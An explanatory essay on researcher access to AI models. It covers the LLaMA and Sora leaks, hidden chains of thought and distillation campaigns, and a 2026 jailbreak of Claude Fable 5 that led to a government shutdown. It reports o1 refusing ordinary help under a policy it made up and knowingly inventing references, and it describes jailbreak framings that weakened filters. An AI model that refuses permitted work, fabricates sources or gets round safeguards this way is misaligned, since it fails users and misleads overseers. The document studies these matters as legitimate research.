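On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They thought Meta's safeguards were so weak that the company "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered instead offering an API or a restricted "sandbox" where researchers could run the model without downloading it.

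Either alternative would have made a leak much less likely, but researchers would have lost most of what set LLaMA apart from the commercial models. The senators partly accepted this, writing that having the full model allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems such as GPT-4 don't readily permit.

Their evidence of harm was thin. They mentioned people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and hold conversations on the app, and a chatbot that Stanford built on the model and took down soon after release, partly because it gave false and troubling answers. Their better argument was that Meta couldn't update copies of LLaMA that strangers had already downloaded, while OpenAI could keep adjusting ChatGPT as people found new ways to abuse it. LLaMA, for example, would pose as somebody's son in a note asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

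Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, thought the risk acceptable because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best commercial models. He also doubted that withholding it would have made much difference, since a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released a strong model. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* also quotes Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, who saw an implied "or else" in the letter and feared that such pressure could restrict open models without any new law.

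Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told employees that Meta remained committed to open science. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that he argued the models' abilities were still limited and said Meta would have to reconsider if AI ever reached superintelligence.

### Why Meta opened Llama 2 more widely

On July 18, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use. People still had to request a download, but Meta no longer limited the model to researchers. Meta received more than 150,000 requests in the first week or so, according to its *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

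Access widened after the leak, but Meta didn't attribute this to the leak. When it announced Llama 2, Meta (2023) cited demand for the first LLaMA, which had drawn more than 100,000 requests from researchers. That is nearly 700 a day between the two releases, too many to check carefully.

The leak may still have influenced the decision, because it exposed the weakness of sharing weights with many approved people. For illustration, if each of 1,000 recipients had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A developer who wants many researchers to have the weights should therefore expect the public to get them too. It can release the weights to everybody, keep them from nearly everybody, or give researchers a more limited form of access.

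Meta had commercial reasons to choose the first option. It made its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI, which sold access to its models. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. A developer with a different business could have responded to the same leak by refusing to share weights with researchers again.

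### Three hours of free Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. It gave several hundred artists, designers and filmmakers free access while it prepared a public release. On November 26, about 20 of them opened it to everyone. They put a page on Hugging Face, under the name PR-Puppets, where visitors could type a description and get a clip of up to ten seconds.

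The artists never had Sora's weights, so they could leak only their access to the model. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that the developer Tibor Blaho examined the page's code and found that it sent requests straight to OpenAI's API with stored login details. OpenAI could end the leak by rejecting those requests.

The group explained itself in an open letter on the same page, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*. Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that about 300 artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would have their Sora films screened through a competition, which the group considered minimal compensation for the publicity OpenAI gained. OpenAI also had to approve every clip before an artist could share it. The signers had expected to be "early testers, red teamers and creative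 partners" (red teamers attack a system to find its flaws), but had come to believe that OpenAI mainly wanted them for advertising.

By the next day the letter had more than 600 signatures, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). Any reader of the page could sign, so the count is weak evidence of what Sora's testers thought. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* reports that one tester, André Allen Anjos, said the protesters didn't represent most artists in the program.

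OpenAI shut off access after about three hours. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* dates the shutdown to Wednesday morning, but Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, dates it to Tuesday, the day of the leak. She quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". The company said that participation was voluntary, that nobody had to use the tool or give feedback, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and events. It had already paid for some Sora projects, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'*.

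OpenAI also said it required only that artists use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details. That requirement sounds much milder than the rule the protesters described. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI counted unreleased clips as confidential.

### What the other testers lost

OpenAI announced the suspension as a response to the leak. If 20 of 300 artists took part, the other 280 lost their access because of something other people did. A short suspension of everyone was reasonable because some of the protesters had signed anonymously, and OpenAI couldn't immediately tell who was involved or whether someone else would put up a second page. After it had identified the accounts behind the page, it had much less reason to keep the others out.

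OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it restored the artists' access. Thirteen days after the leak, on December 9, it released Sora to paying ChatGPT customers. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 early users had made over 500,000 requests in nine months, or roughly 1,800 a day. At that rate, they would have made about 24,000 requests in the 13 days without access, less than 5% of the total. This was a minor interruption for most of them, though it might have mattered more to an artist with an exhibition that week.

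Some testers may have lost more because of where they lived. They came from over 60 countries, but OpenAI excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area from the December launch (*Sora is here*, 2024). Unless OpenAI reopened the old accounts, a tester in Paris couldn't use Sora again that month, even with a paid subscription. Testers elsewhere went from free, unlimited use to a subscription, and the cheaper plan allowed at most 50 videos a month.

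OpenAI continued to give outsiders special access. The reviewer Marques Brownlee published his review of Sora before the official launch, according to The Washington Times (2024). On launch day, a small group of invited testers could make videos of people, which most customers could not yet do, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). Neither article specifies whether any of the suspended artists were among these testers.

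The suspension probably did little damage to safety testing. OpenAI had a separate group of outside red teamers in nine countries, who tested Sora from September into December. Tom's Guide wrote that OpenAI had removed access for everyone with permission to try Sora. If that included the red teamers, they must have got it back within two weeks. Their work mattered more to the public than the artists' did. For example, they found that setting a scene in a hospital or a science fiction story weakened the filters against sexual content, and OpenAI then added more protections. A long suspension shortly before release could have left faults like this undiscovered.

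The artists also contributed to safety testing, since OpenAI built some of its tests from prompts collected in the early program. When OpenAI locked them out, it lost a little information about how people would use Sora.

No one appears to have traced stricter terms in later programs to this leak. OpenAI launched the next version, Sora 2, with limited invitations and a ban on uploading videos or realistic pictures of people. The *Sora 2 System Card* attributes these limits to risks that OpenAI did not yet fully understand. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on April 26, 2026.

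### Access without the right to speak

Researchers as well as artists should take the protesters' argument seriously. If a developer decides which results a tester may show, the public learns from that tester only what the developer is willing to reveal. Outsiders lose little when the tester loses access. The tester may not lose much either, so the threat of suspension is a weak reason to follow the developer's rules.

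Confidentiality also makes it hard to know how other testers feel. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* relays the Washington Post's view that the protest was unusual because companies tightly control what early testers say. A nondisclosure agreement limited what one tester who had not joined the protest could say. Anjos may have been right that most artists disagreed with the protest, but the public could not check.

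Still, the artists benefited from their access even without a right to publish. They could use an expensive tool as much as they liked, and OpenAI listened to some of their feedback. After artists explained that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, OpenAI let paying customers download videos without one.

Apart from publicity, the leak also seems to have achieved nothing that the letter could not have achieved alone. The protesters objected to unpaid work and control over speech, and three hours of public access changed neither. Artnet News' *Artists with early access to A.I. tool release blistering open letter* reports that when asked whether a public release would settle their complaint about gatekeeping, they referred the reporter back to the letter. If they had published only the letter, they would have risked their own accounts, but OpenAI would have had no security reason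 to suspend the other 280.

Ryan Morrison, a reporter at Tom's Guide, thought early testers should save their criticism until a product is public and other people can try it. The Sora artists would have had to wait two weeks. His advice is poor for someone who finds a dangerous flaw, because a warning published after release can't affect the decision to release. Evaluators who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI face the same difficulty if the company must approve what they publish.

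## Copying by competitors and hidden chains of thought

A developer can't take back text that a competitor has already used to train a model, whereas OpenAI could end the Sora leak by shutting off access. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is especially valuable for such training, and safety researchers want to read it too. OpenAI has never shown its customers the raw chain of thought. Google showed it until May 2025, then replaced it with summaries. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs because of copying by competitors.

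### What researchers and competitors learn from raw reasoning

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives two examples of reasoning that revealed something the answer did not. A user asked the o1 model for a study plan, apparently to apply to a Chinese university, and o1 replied only that it couldn't help. Its reasoning showed that it had made up a policy under which writing the plan would count as cheating. Another user asked for papers on a technical problem. o1 noted in its reasoning that it couldn't produce real references and must not invent any, but it gave some in its answer anyway. OpenAI searched for the first one and couldn't find it. Someone who saw only the answer would probably have taken the false reference for an ordinary mistake.

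OpenAI also had GPT-4o check about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1, for signs of deception. GPT-4o read both the reasoning and the answers and flagged 180 responses, or 0.17%. In about half of these, the model had withheld information because of a policy it had made up. In another 43, it had invented information, and its reasoning suggested that it knew. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on a small test set, so these counts are approximate. Outsiders can't repeat the check without the raw reasoning.

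Competitors also want a model's chain of thought for distillation, which means training their own model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). If the teacher answers a math problem with "42", the student has only a token or two to learn from. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the student can also learn which methods the teacher tried, and where and how it corrected mistakes.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much a model's reasoning adds when another model is trained on its output. The company trained copies of one student model. Some learned only from what customers normally see, which is answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, while others also got the exact reasoning. The students with the exact reasoning did better, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. He doesn't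 report the size of the difference, which matters because if a competitor can get most of the benefit from summaries, hiding the exact reasoning hinders researchers a lot and barely slows the competitor down.

### OpenAI hides o1's reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed the model's chain of thought on several sample problems, but customers got only a model-written summary. OpenAI said it decided to hide the full chain of thought after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning. It admitted that this had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answers.

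OpenAI wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. The company therefore couldn't train the reasoning to follow its policies or please customers, because the model might learn to leave its worst plans out of the text. But reasoning without that training may contain things OpenAI doesn't want the public to read, so the company hid it.

This is a good argument against training the chain of thought to look acceptable. It's a weaker argument for hiding the chain of thought from everyone, since safety researchers expect to find unpleasant material and could have read it under an agreement. Competitive advantage better explains why OpenAI announced no exception for researchers, although it had announced one for Codex.

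Customers had never had access to o1's raw reasoning, so OpenAI withdrew nothing, but researchers could still see less than before. They could ask earlier models to reason step by step and read the reasoning in the answer. o1 did much of this reasoning in text that customers paid for but couldn't see, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

OpenAI also warned people who asked about the hidden text. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that users got emails accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards". Users could lose access to the model for further violations. Some thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had caused the warning, and others blamed the word "reasoning" alone.

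Some of the people OpenAI warned tested models professionally. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a warning in the chat after telling the model *not* to mention its "reasoning trace", according to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*. OpenAI's filter seems to have reacted to the phrase regardless of the user's intent. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got the email after a series of jailbreaks. 80 Level quotes his complaint that he was now "on the get banned list" although he was "researching for good". His jailbreaks, rather than any question about reasoning, may have triggered the warning. OpenAI threatened him with a ban even though it had extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities eight months earlier.

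### Google replaces raw reasoning with summaries

Until May 2025, people could read Gemini's raw reasoning in AI Studio, Google's website where developers try out its models. Google had removed the reasoning from the API some months before. At its annual developer conference that May, the company replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio with summaries and gave API customers summaries too.

Developers objected in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum. Many had used the raw reasoning to find where the model misread a prompt. One noted that customers could no longer verify how many reasoning tokens Google billed them for. Others valued the reasoning because it was more honest than the answer. One user said the reasoning might include both an observation that he was clearly wrong and a plan to praise him anyway. A researcher who studies flattery would look for this mismatch between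 the reasoning and the answer.

Google's staff were sympathetic but didn't reverse the change. One employee conceded that the summaries lacked the depth and nuance developers needed. Logan Kilpatrick, who had defended the Codex shutdown for OpenAI in 2023 and now worked at Google, called the summaries "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasoned in full. He said very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, so summaries made the app a better product. For AI Studio, he accepted that developers had a good case and called the return of raw reasoning "something we can explore". Another product manager promised earlier notice of changes and asked users to help improve the summaries.

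Several users suspected that Google wanted to prevent distillation, though neither Kilpatrick nor the product manager mentioned it in these replies. The order of events gives the suspicion some support. Google first removed raw reasoning from the API, where a program can collect it in bulk, and left it on a website that people mostly use by hand. But that probably prevented much of the large-scale copying already, so it's less clear why Google then needed to remove the reasoning from the website too.

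In February 2026, Google reported that it had disrupted attempts to copy Gemini's abilities, including some aimed at its full reasoning, and attributed them to "researchers and private sector companies globally". In a short announcement of the report, Google (2026) mentioned only private companies and called the attempts corporate espionage. The difference matters to academics because Google disabled accounts as part of its response. Google did not give distillation as the reason for the May 2025 change in either passage.

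Google does not seem to have brought the raw text back. It still described summaries in its documentation from the time of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a September 2026 model.

### The copying of Claude

Anthropic was more open at first, showing the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. When it released Claude 4 that May, it said it would need to summarize only the longest chains of thought, about 5% of the total, and that customers who needed the originals could contact its sales team. A user in *Massive Regression* pointed out that one of Google's competitors still returned full reasoning 95% of the time. A moderator had removed the competitor's name, but the figure matches Anthropic's.

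On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
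| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses and other data attached to the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Fox News had received no reply from the three companies when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, and Anthropic told the outlet it could not precisely measure how much their models had gained. China has rejected such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

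Hiding a model's reasoning can stop only part of the copying. DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to obtain Claude's reasoning, but MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and mainly targeted coding and tool use, which a competitor can learn a lot about from ordinary output. That month, OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to more sophisticated methods, in a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

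Anthropic responded to the copying by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people had most often exploited those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and security researchers who had nothing to do with the copying now had to satisfy stricter checks. Anthropic stated its reason publicly, so there is less doubt about it than about why OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service.

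How much this hinders researchers is harder to judge, because Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement what the new checks involved. A professor at a large university can probably satisfy them in a few minutes, but someone without an institution may have more trouble, as they might with the registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

Anthropic also built systems to detect copying in its API traffic, and these could flag some legitimate research. The company lists large volumes of requests, repetitive prompts and a focus on a few abilities as typical signs of copying. A researcher who tests for bias by sending thousands of slightly different prompts would show all three. Volume per account is a poor way to identify copying, because the fraudulent accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, fewer than many academic studies need. Coordination between accounts is a better sign,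 since the copiers used hundreds of accounts and a researcher normally uses one.

Anthropic also said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. If such a safeguard altered what suspected copiers received, a researcher whom Anthropic had flagged by mistake might publish findings about outputs that ordinary customers never see. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%.

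### Identity checks in exchange for access

OpenAI introduced identity checks before Anthropic tightened its own. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models and features, and it warned that this could apply to summaries of reasoning too. A user in *Massive Regression* claimed that only trusted partner companies could get the summaries, which seems to overstate the requirement.

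Some of Google's customers were willing to identify themselves if they got raw reasoning in return. One proposed that Google ask developers for identification and also that it allow a limited number of raw requests a day through the API. Exchanging identification for raw reasoning would be better for researchers than Anthropic's stricter checks, which brought them no new access.

A daily limit would work only with reliable identity checks. At 100 chains of thought a day, a researcher could finish a modest study in a week, while one account would need about four years to collect 150,000, the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. But someone with 1,000 fake accounts could collect that many in two days. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so a developer would probably have to limit raw reasoning to people whom a university or another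 known institution had vouched for.

### Tighter protection in late 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt, begun in early July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models. People associated with Moonshot were at the center of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. More than 4,000 users made 16,000 suspicious requests, some of which may have failed. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

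Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested the attacks in early July and reported them privately. After the companies acknowledged the report, the same attacks no longer worked. The researchers' paper is dated August 10, almost two weeks after OpenAI had fully stopped the July campaign, so the copiers can't have learned their methods from it. OpenAI would have had reason to tighten its protections even without the researchers' report.

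OpenAI's later report on distillation showed how weak the earlier protections had been. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time on average. With the updated safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, they succeeded 0.2% of the time. Real attackers may be less capable than OpenAI's. Still, for a while a competitor that ignored the rules may have been able to read much of Astra's reasoning, while researchers who followed the rules saw only summaries. The LLaMA leak had a similar effect.

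The new protections also affect ordinary use. O'Shei reports that when someone edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that came after it. This could complicate experiments that change one message and compare how the model continues. O'Shei mainly objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, because it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions.

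### Who can see the reasoning now, and how far to trust a summary

By late 2026, ordinary customers of OpenAI and Google could see at most summaries of the models' reasoning. In September, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of reconstructing the full reasoning of Anthropic's models. The terms of OpenAI's Researcher Access Program don't promise raw reasoning. Some evaluators have seen more under private agreements. OpenAI, for example, let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read GPT-5's reasoning before its release in 2025. Everyone else can study raw reasoning in models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, but that won't show them what Astra wrote before giving a particular answer.

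Public evidence on how accurate the summaries are is poor. One user in *Massive Regression* found that Google's were "often just plain wrong" because the smaller model that wrote them misread the original. Another reported that the reasoning often disappeared in Chinese conversations. These are anecdotes from customers who were already angry about the change. A proper test would compare many summaries with the originals, which outsiders can't do while developers hide the originals.

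Raw reasoning may mislead people as well. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of it, and that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He compared a summary to a teacher's explanation, which may leave out false starts to help students understand. In several experiments, models trained on false reasoning with correct answers solved problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore help a model reach the right answer without reliably describing how it did so.

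If the same holds for frontier models, raw reasoning is less useful to safety researchers than it appears, but accurate reasoning also matters less to a competitor. OpenAI's study is more direct evidence that competitors benefit from the exact text, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Safety researchers can also use a chain of thought that is only sometimes accurate, by treating a suspicious passage as a reason to test the model further. OpenAI used such a chain of thought when it looked for deception in o1-preview.

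## The jailbreak report that shut down Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, three days after launching them. Amazon had told the US government about a jailbreak in Fable, and the government had barred foreign nationals from using either model. OpenAI and Google chose to hide their models' reasoning, but Anthropic had to switch off Fable even though it wanted to keep it available.

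### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software. Everyone else could use Fable 5. When Fable's filters detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, they passed it to a weaker model, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.

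Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't make any model immune to jailbreaks.

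Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within two days. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, heard instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, so it isn't clear whether Amazon volunteered the information. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which doesn't name them.

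On Friday afternoon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

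Talks continued over the weekend. On Monday, the Commerce Department was due to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, including Nicholas Carlini, whose earlier team had copied part of OpenAI's models. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, after nearly three weeks.

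### Where officials and Anthropic disagree

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how the company handled the problem. The table compares what Anthropic's side said with what officials, or people familiar with their thinking, told reporters. Most of it comes from two Axios articles, the one on the shutdown and *They screwed us* (2026).

| | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
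| Fable's release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway | The government knew about the launch in advance and did not object |
| Response to Amazon's report | Anthropic's first position was that it would do nothing | The company never refused to resolve the issue |
| Talks on Friday | Officials spent hours early in the day asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable | A call at 1 p.m. gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat |
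| Foreign access to Mythos | Anthropic had given access to an organization tied to the Chinese Communist Party | Anthropic removed a telecom company's access without any threat of export controls |

The officials' accounts of Friday are hard to reconcile. Officials who spoke to Cai and Haslett said the administration tried to reach Amodei only after a White House meeting that morning, and a person close to Anthropic said the first request for him came at about noon. That leaves little time for hours of talks early in the day, unless officials were speaking to other executives.

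Anthropic's side has also described the government's role in two different ways. One source said officials had not objected to the launch, while the company later claimed they had explicitly approved it. Axios cites no document showing that approval.

Officials have a better argument about what Anthropic could have done after it learned of the jailbreak. One person familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The company might have suspended only Fable for a few days, which could have let organizations keep using Mythos 5 for defense. But Anthropic couldn't have built a fix in 90 minutes. It needed more than two weeks to train a new filter and bring Fable back.

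### How dangerous the finding was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models and that all eight could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

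Anthropic also argues that the jailbreak didn't produce anything its safeguards are meant to prevent. It sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to slip through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, Amazon only got answers to requests within that margin.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a failure in the margin makes a serious failure more likely. Officials had some reason to think it does, since Amazon had found the gap within days and safeguards that fail on a minor request might fail on a dangerous one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that attacks on closed models were improving, with the UK's AI Security Institute developing a powerful new method in February (CNAS, 2026). A White House official told Cai and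 Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". But the Commerce Department's letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the threat.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that issued the order, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this account is correct, it is the strongest evidence against the order, because the researchers' view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown.

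The most useful outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty program. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that Amazon's researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that no developer could block such requests without making its model worse at repairing software. Anthropic chose her to read the report, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, the administration cast her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her argument.

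Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, made a similar point about proofs of concept, code that shows a vulnerability is real. Attackers can build on this code, and defenders can use it to understand and repair a flaw. Stamos told Axios, for *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks without human help. If he is right, Amazon's method gave attackers a starting point they could already get from other models.

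### The security leaders' letter

Stamos organized an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. The group sent the letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 14, according to SC Media. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 within days. The signers included Moussouris and the chief executive of the security company Sophos, as well as a security researcher at Nvidia and executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google.

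They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it. Attackers could still use other models, including Chinese ones beyond the reach of US export rules, while companies that obeyed the order could not use Fable to fix their software. In *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the shutdown cut short an early period in which security teams were learning what such models could do.

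The signers knew a great deal about defending software, so their letter is good evidence of what defenders lost. It is weaker evidence that Amazon's finding was harmless, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report, and Stamos relied partly on conversations with technical staff involved in the dispute.

### Whether the jailbreak was the only reason

The administration had been losing patience with Anthropic before Amazon called. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened export controls over the telecom company's access to Mythos. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a group linked to China had gained access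 to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the order, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*.

The scope of the order supports a second motive, worry about foreign access. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable, but that was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organizations, which were already allowed to use it with fewer safeguards. Worry about foreign access explains that decision better, and it also explains why US organizations got Mythos 5 back first.

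Politics may also have influenced the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, pointed to the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic and asked whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. A White House official told Axios that the order was completely unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

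Amazon's report probably determined the timing of the controls. Officials named it as their concern, and they lifted the controls after Anthropic built a filter against the particular method it described. But they might have found another reason to act if Amazon had kept the finding private.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick set three conditions in a letter seen by Reuters and summarized in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. The department can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. A change in circumstances is such a broad ground that customers' access now depends on the department's continued consent as well as Anthropic's.

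Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government expanded access to the models and their safeguards before release, so that officials can test them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments give more access to government testers but none to independent researchers.

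Independent researchers did get a new reporting channel. Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable, and it said it was creating a team to monitor key channels for such reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take someone beyond what existing tools can do?
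- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same work. A scale agreed in advance might have given both sides a better basis for their argument on June 12. But the government would not have had to follow it, and the companies drafting it have an interest in low scores for their own models.

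### What researchers got back

Fable returned in July with a stricter filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, and that when a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable had sent risky requests to a weaker model since its launch, but the new filter does so more often. Anthropic admits that the filter also catches more harmless requests during "routine coding and debugging", but doesn't say how many more.

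Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that most organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She also thinks every US developer is now under pressure to make its filters oversensitive to avoid similar controls. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the returned model refused basic biology questions. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

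The new filter also complicates research on the model itself. Suppose Fable solves 80% of a set of programming problems and Opus 4.8 solves 50%. If the filter sends a tenth of the problems to Opus, a researcher who counts every answer will measure 77%. Anthropic tells users when it redirects a request, so she can discard those problems, but they are probably the ones closest to security work. Her result would then describe Fable only on the problems the filter lets through. Results from before June 12 also can't be compared directly with results from after July 1.

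### A loss that goodwill could not prevent

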